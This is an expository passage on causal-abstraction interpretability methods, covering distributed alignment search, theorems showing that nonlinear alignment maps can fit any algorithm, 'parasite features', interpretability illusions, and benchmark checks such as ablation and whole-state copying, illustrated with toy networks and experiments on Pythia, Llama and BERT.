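To judge an interchange, researchers need to know what the output should have been. Causal abstraction provides this by pairing the network with an algorithm whose steps people understand. Write A(o, v) for the algorithm's output on input o when someone forces one of its intermediate variables to take the value v, and g for the part of the network after the chosen layer. The network implements the algorithm, in this sense, if

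g(z′) = A(o_b, t(o_s))

for every base input o_b and source input o_s. Here z′ is the base state after the swap and t(o_s) is the variable's value for the source.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show why the choice of coordinates matters. The network should output "true" only when both inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two neurons, adds those values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

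| Inputs | Neurons | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34, 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's first input with the source's gives the algorithm two true inputs, so it outputs "true". Copying the first neuron's value from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which has a score of −0.26, so the network outputs "false". But if we first undo the rotation, the two coordinates are the inputs themselves. Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true". The network implements the algorithm, but the algorithm's inputs correspond to the unrotated coordinates rather than to individual neurons.

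For a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it:

1. Choose an algorithm, the variable to locate, a layer, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm with the swapped variable to get the correct output y* = A(o_b, t(o_s)).
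3. Multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix R. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, then multiply by Rᵀ to return to the original coordinates.
4. Run the rest of the network on the result z′ and compute the cross-entropy loss, L(R) = −Σ log p(y* | z′), summed over the pairs.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to lower the loss. The network's weights stay fixed.
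6. Report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the network's most likely output is y*.

Someone has to choose k by trial and error. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it along with the rotation.

When k = 1, the swap has a simple form:

z′ = z_b + (d·(z_s − z_b))d,

where d is the first row of R. The same vector d reads the concept and writes it. In the shoe example, height had the reading direction (1, −1) and the writing direction (1, 0), so no one-dimensional rotation could swap height and leave brightness alone. If R can be any invertible matrix, the swap becomes z_b + (w·(z_s − z_b))a, where the reading direction w and the writing direction a can differ as long as w·a = 1.

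Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects. The network should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, while A, B, C, C is false. The natural algorithm first computes two variables, which record whether each pair matches. DAS located these variables in the first layer with 100% accuracy in its best setting, compared with 60% for a search over groups of neurons and 50% for guessing. By the third layer, its accuracy was close to 50%. These scores are for the pairs used in training.

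The second experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence entails another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The variable tested was whether the first word entails the second, and DAS again reached 100% accuracy. A second rotation, trained inside the subspace DAS had found, split it almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. So the layer apparently stored the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same check scored about 50% in the first experiment, which suggests that the subspace there held the result of the comparison and not the objects.

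### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS uses rotations, but causal abstraction itself allows any invertible alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a theorem shows that this freedom makes the test meaningless. It has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- No layer merges two different inputs.
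- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task has an alignment map under which every interchange gives the correct output. Because no two inputs share a state, a map can assign any coordinates to each state, with one set for the variable and another for everything else. Swapping then creates combinations of coordinates that no input produces. The map can send each combination to a state from which the network gives the required output, and the third assumption ensures that such a state exists. This resembles the problem with unrestricted readers, for which an injective encoder contains every concept.

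Such a map would amount to an enormous lookup table, so the theorem doesn't show that training could find one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether it could, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. On the task of comparing pairs, linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer, as in the original study, but nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the type of map. Even when the network was untrained and could not do the task, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy.

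They also studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. In the largest model, the nonlinear maps were nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

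Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that this is a good reason to use only linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Using only linear maps would also miss concepts that are encoded nonlinearly, like the direction of motion in the cell-by-cell model.

Two of their results limit the conclusion. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that did not appear in the training sentences, so testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose some spurious matches. Also, one algorithm for comparing pairs, which copies the first object and makes the whole comparison in the last step, scored near 50% with every type of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too. Further experiments suggested that the reversible networks used as maps were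 too small to find it, because the tested network's states seemed to contain the first object. A low score from DAS is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

### Parasite features

Even a linear map can produce a spurious match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a map can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that steers the output. The joined pair, called a parasite feature, passes the interchange test even though the network never connects the two directions.

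Their introductory example is a false rule of English in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so "The man next to the counter" would take "is" and "The woman next to the counter" would take "are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule. But suppose one layer has a neuron for the subject's gender with no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Let the state be (gender, number), with −1 for masculine or singular and 1 for feminine or plural. The later layers use only the second coordinate and output "are" when it is positive. "Man" gives (−1, −1) and "woman" gives (1, −1).

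Now use the reading direction w = (1, 0) and the writing direction a = (1, 1), which satisfy w·a = 1. The swap measures the difference in gender and adds it to both coordinates:

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| man (−1, −1) | woman (1, −1) | (1, 1) | are |
| woman (1, −1) | man (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) | is |
| man (−1, −1) | man (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | is |

Swapping in a woman produces "are" and swapping in a man produces "is", as the false rule predicts. But the gender neuron still has no connections, so the swap itself transferred the information from gender to number.

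This works whenever the strength of the writing can be set correctly. Let λ be the amount by which the swap moves the state along the steering direction for each unit of difference in the property. It has to be large enough for the difference between the two groups to carry any state across the boundary between outputs, and small enough for differences within a group not to. If the groups lie more than δ on either side of zero, states reach at most m along the steering direction, and the output is certain to change beyond a threshold s, the first requirement is λ > (m + s)/2δ. The second is λ < gap/spread, where the gap is the smallest distance from any state to the threshold and the spread is the largest difference within a group. A suitable λ exists if

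(m + s)/2δ < gap/spread,

and Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map then passes the test on every pair of inputs. The condition is easy to meet when the groups are compact and far apart, which is also when a probe works well.

Rotations are more constrained because they read and write along the same vector. In the example, a rotation that uses the direction halfway between gender and number moves "man" only to (0, 0), which is on the boundary. But if the gender neuron took the values −2 and 2, the same rotation would move "man" to (0, 1) and the verb would become "are". The researchers prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the groups to be further apart.

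They then looked for parasite features in real models. Their alignment maps rotate the whole activation and apply a further linear map to only two of its coordinates, so they are slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1b and Qwen2-1.5b. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did about as well, making the target verb form roughly 12 times more likely relative to the other form. In Llama-3.1-8B, another map made a review's topic (food or entertainment) control whether the model called the review positive or negative.

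### The carried one

A plausible hypothesis is more worrying than the idea that gender controls verb number, which nobody would seriously propose. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Mueller and colleagues proposed this carried 1 as a variable that a model might compute. If the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carry, swapping its carry value of 0 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

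Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right. Rotations could not locate the variable for the carried one in the model, but the slightly more flexible maps could. Someone who looked only at interchange accuracy would conclude that they had found this variable in a two-dimensional subspace at layer 20.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed that subspace and let the model continue. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left an average of 99.12%. About 45% of sums need a carry if the final digits are random, so a model that never carried could get at most about 55% right. The subspace therefore can't be the model's only source of the carry. The model could still use the subspace when it is intact, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

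In a second check, they trained maps to use the same variable to change answers by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every map reached at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition lets a carried one change the answer by 7, so the success with 10 is not good evidence either.

They also plotted how the model's output changed across the plane that the map found. For each point, they moved a random prompt's state there and coloured the point by the change in output. For the carried 1 and the false gender rule, all the original prompts lay in a region where the output did not change. The property separated the prompts along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. By contrast, for subject-verb number, which is a genuine feature, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones.

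The example with "man" and "woman" has the same geometry as the suspicious plots. Both states have −1 as their second coordinate, so they lie on the same side of the boundary between "is" and "are", and only the swap moves a state across it.

The experiments show only that this subspace is a poor candidate for where Llama stores the carried one. Llama may still store it nonlinearly or somewhere else.

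### The earlier dispute over illusions

A similar problem had already caused a dispute. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues built a network with one input x and three hidden neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃. Neurons h₁ and h₃ equal x, and h₂ is always 0. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Neuron h₁ is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. Neuron h₂ is dormant, because changing it would change the output but no input activates it.

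Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third neuron. If the source's input is larger than the base's by 1, the swap adds ½ to each of the first two neurons. The output rises by 2 × ½ = 1, just as it would if we had copied the third neuron. The experiment would therefore identify a subspace that plays no part in the network's normal computation. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

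Their paper also describes a way to check for an illusion, which is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap with what is left. Here only the second neuron is left, and because it is 0 in both runs, the effect disappears. An effect that stayed about the same would have been evidence against an illusion. Comparing how much real activations vary along the two parts also helps.

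Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply, as summarised in *Parasite Features*, that a faithful representation may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses such directions is not necessarily unfaithful. The toy network supports this. It writes x along (1, 0, 1), half of which lies in the ignored first neuron, and a swap along that direction copies the input correctly.

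In Sutter, Yao and colleagues' view, the fault is joining two directions that the model doesn't connect, rather than using ignored directions, and Makelov's illusions are a special case. A parasite feature doesn't need a disconnected direction, because a model may use gender elsewhere, for example to choose between "he" and "she". It doesn't need a dormant direction either, since the model uses number all the time, and this makes parasite features harder to detect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from a model's usual states from those that activate hidden pathways. Parasite features are the second kind, but the edited state may be one that often occurs for other inputs.

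The new definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent", and its weak point is that the paper defines this term only informally. The paper gives two conditions, either of which should usually be enough: the properties are unrelated in the data, or movement along one direction doesn't affect the boundary set by the other. Gender and verb number clearly satisfy the first. A carried one and a change of ten are closely related in arithmetic, so the diagnosis there depends on the geometry, the ablation and the other step sizes.

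### Which methods locate known variables

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, a benchmark that scores methods by how often an interchange on a proposed variable changes the output in the way an algorithm predicts. Its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and facts about cities, where a method might have to change a city's country. DAS did best at locating variables. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

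MIB was the basis of a shared task later that year, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The only team to enter methods for locating variables improved on earlier scores by using low-dimensional and nonlinear projections of the activations. Given the theorem on nonlinear maps, this gain could mean that the methods found variables that linear maps miss, or that they had more freedom to create the right answers.

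Tanyel and Ayvaz found a different reason to doubt high scores. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, DAS scored a median of two to three times as high as copying the entire state from the source. That seems impossible, because the entire state contains whatever DAS found.

Copying part of a state can change the output more than copying all of it. Suppose the state changes by (4, 3) from base to source, and the output equals the second coordinate. Copying the whole state raises the output by 3. Copying only the part of the change along (1, 2)/√5 raises it by 4, and copying only the part along the perpendicular direction, (2, −1)/√5, lowers it by 1. The two partial effects add up to the full effect, and the first exceeds it because the second is negative. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects add up approximately in any network when the changes are small enough.

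DAS tends to find a direction whose effect on the output is larger than the source input's, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the target output becomes more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the source input's effect instead of maximising the target's probability. At the last state before the output, this removed most of the excess effect in all fourteen models they tested. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a method has isolated the concept.

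They also found that CausalGym's released code had swapped the base and source positions, which affected the results on 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this, probes and differences of class means rose nearly to the level of whole-state copying on those tasks, but DAS still scored highest. On selectivity, which CausalGym also reports, DAS beat whole-state copying on the median task only in the two smallest of the nine models.

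Accuracy only partly reflects this excess effect, because a swap that makes the right word slightly more likely than its rival counts the same as one that makes it overwhelmingly more likely. But an excess can still raise accuracy. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, DAS was often more accurate than whole-state copying at the places in the network where it had a larger effect.

### Further checks after a passed test

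High interchange accuracy shows that a certain kind of edit can make the model behave as if the concept had changed, on inputs like those tested. That may be all an engineer needs to control the model. But high accuracy doesn't show that the model normally computes the concept, or that it uses the same subspace without an intervention. It also doesn't rule out other algorithms that match the network equally well, a problem that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines.

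Comparing the learned direction with whole-state copying takes little extra work. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend copying the entire state at the same place, both alone and together with other parts of the sentence, and reporting the learned direction's effect as a multiple of the larger of the two results. If the learned direction has a clear effect where whole-state copying has none, the direction is not evidence that the model uses that place. Of 4,630 places where whole-state copying had no clear effect, the direction learned by DAS had one at 4,300.

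Holding attention fixed can show how the edit works. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, and the researchers edited the state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10. Editing along the DAS direction had 8.5 times the effect of copying the whole state. When they fixed every later head's attention weights at their values from the unedited run, the effect of the DAS edit fell by 89%, so the edit had worked mostly by changing where later layers attended.

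The comparison can miss an illusory direction because, as in Makelov's toy network, copying that direction can have exactly the same effect as copying the whole state. Copying the whole state is also unsuitable when a test requires other concepts to stay the same, such as when changing a city's country but not its language.

Other checks cover some of these gaps. An alignment map that also succeeds on an untrained network, or on a rule the trained model doesn't follow, is too flexible for its success to be strong evidence. Testing with new vocabulary can reveal whether a map has memorised its training inputs. Ablation tests whether the model needs the subspace, while interchange tests only whether the subspace can control the output. The subspace thought to hold the carried one passed the interchange test but failed the ablation test. If an ablation does hurt performance, the damage should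 be concentrated on inputs that require the concept. Ablating a real carried one should make the model get 27 + 64 wrong, which requires a carry, but still get 18 + 11 right, which doesn't.
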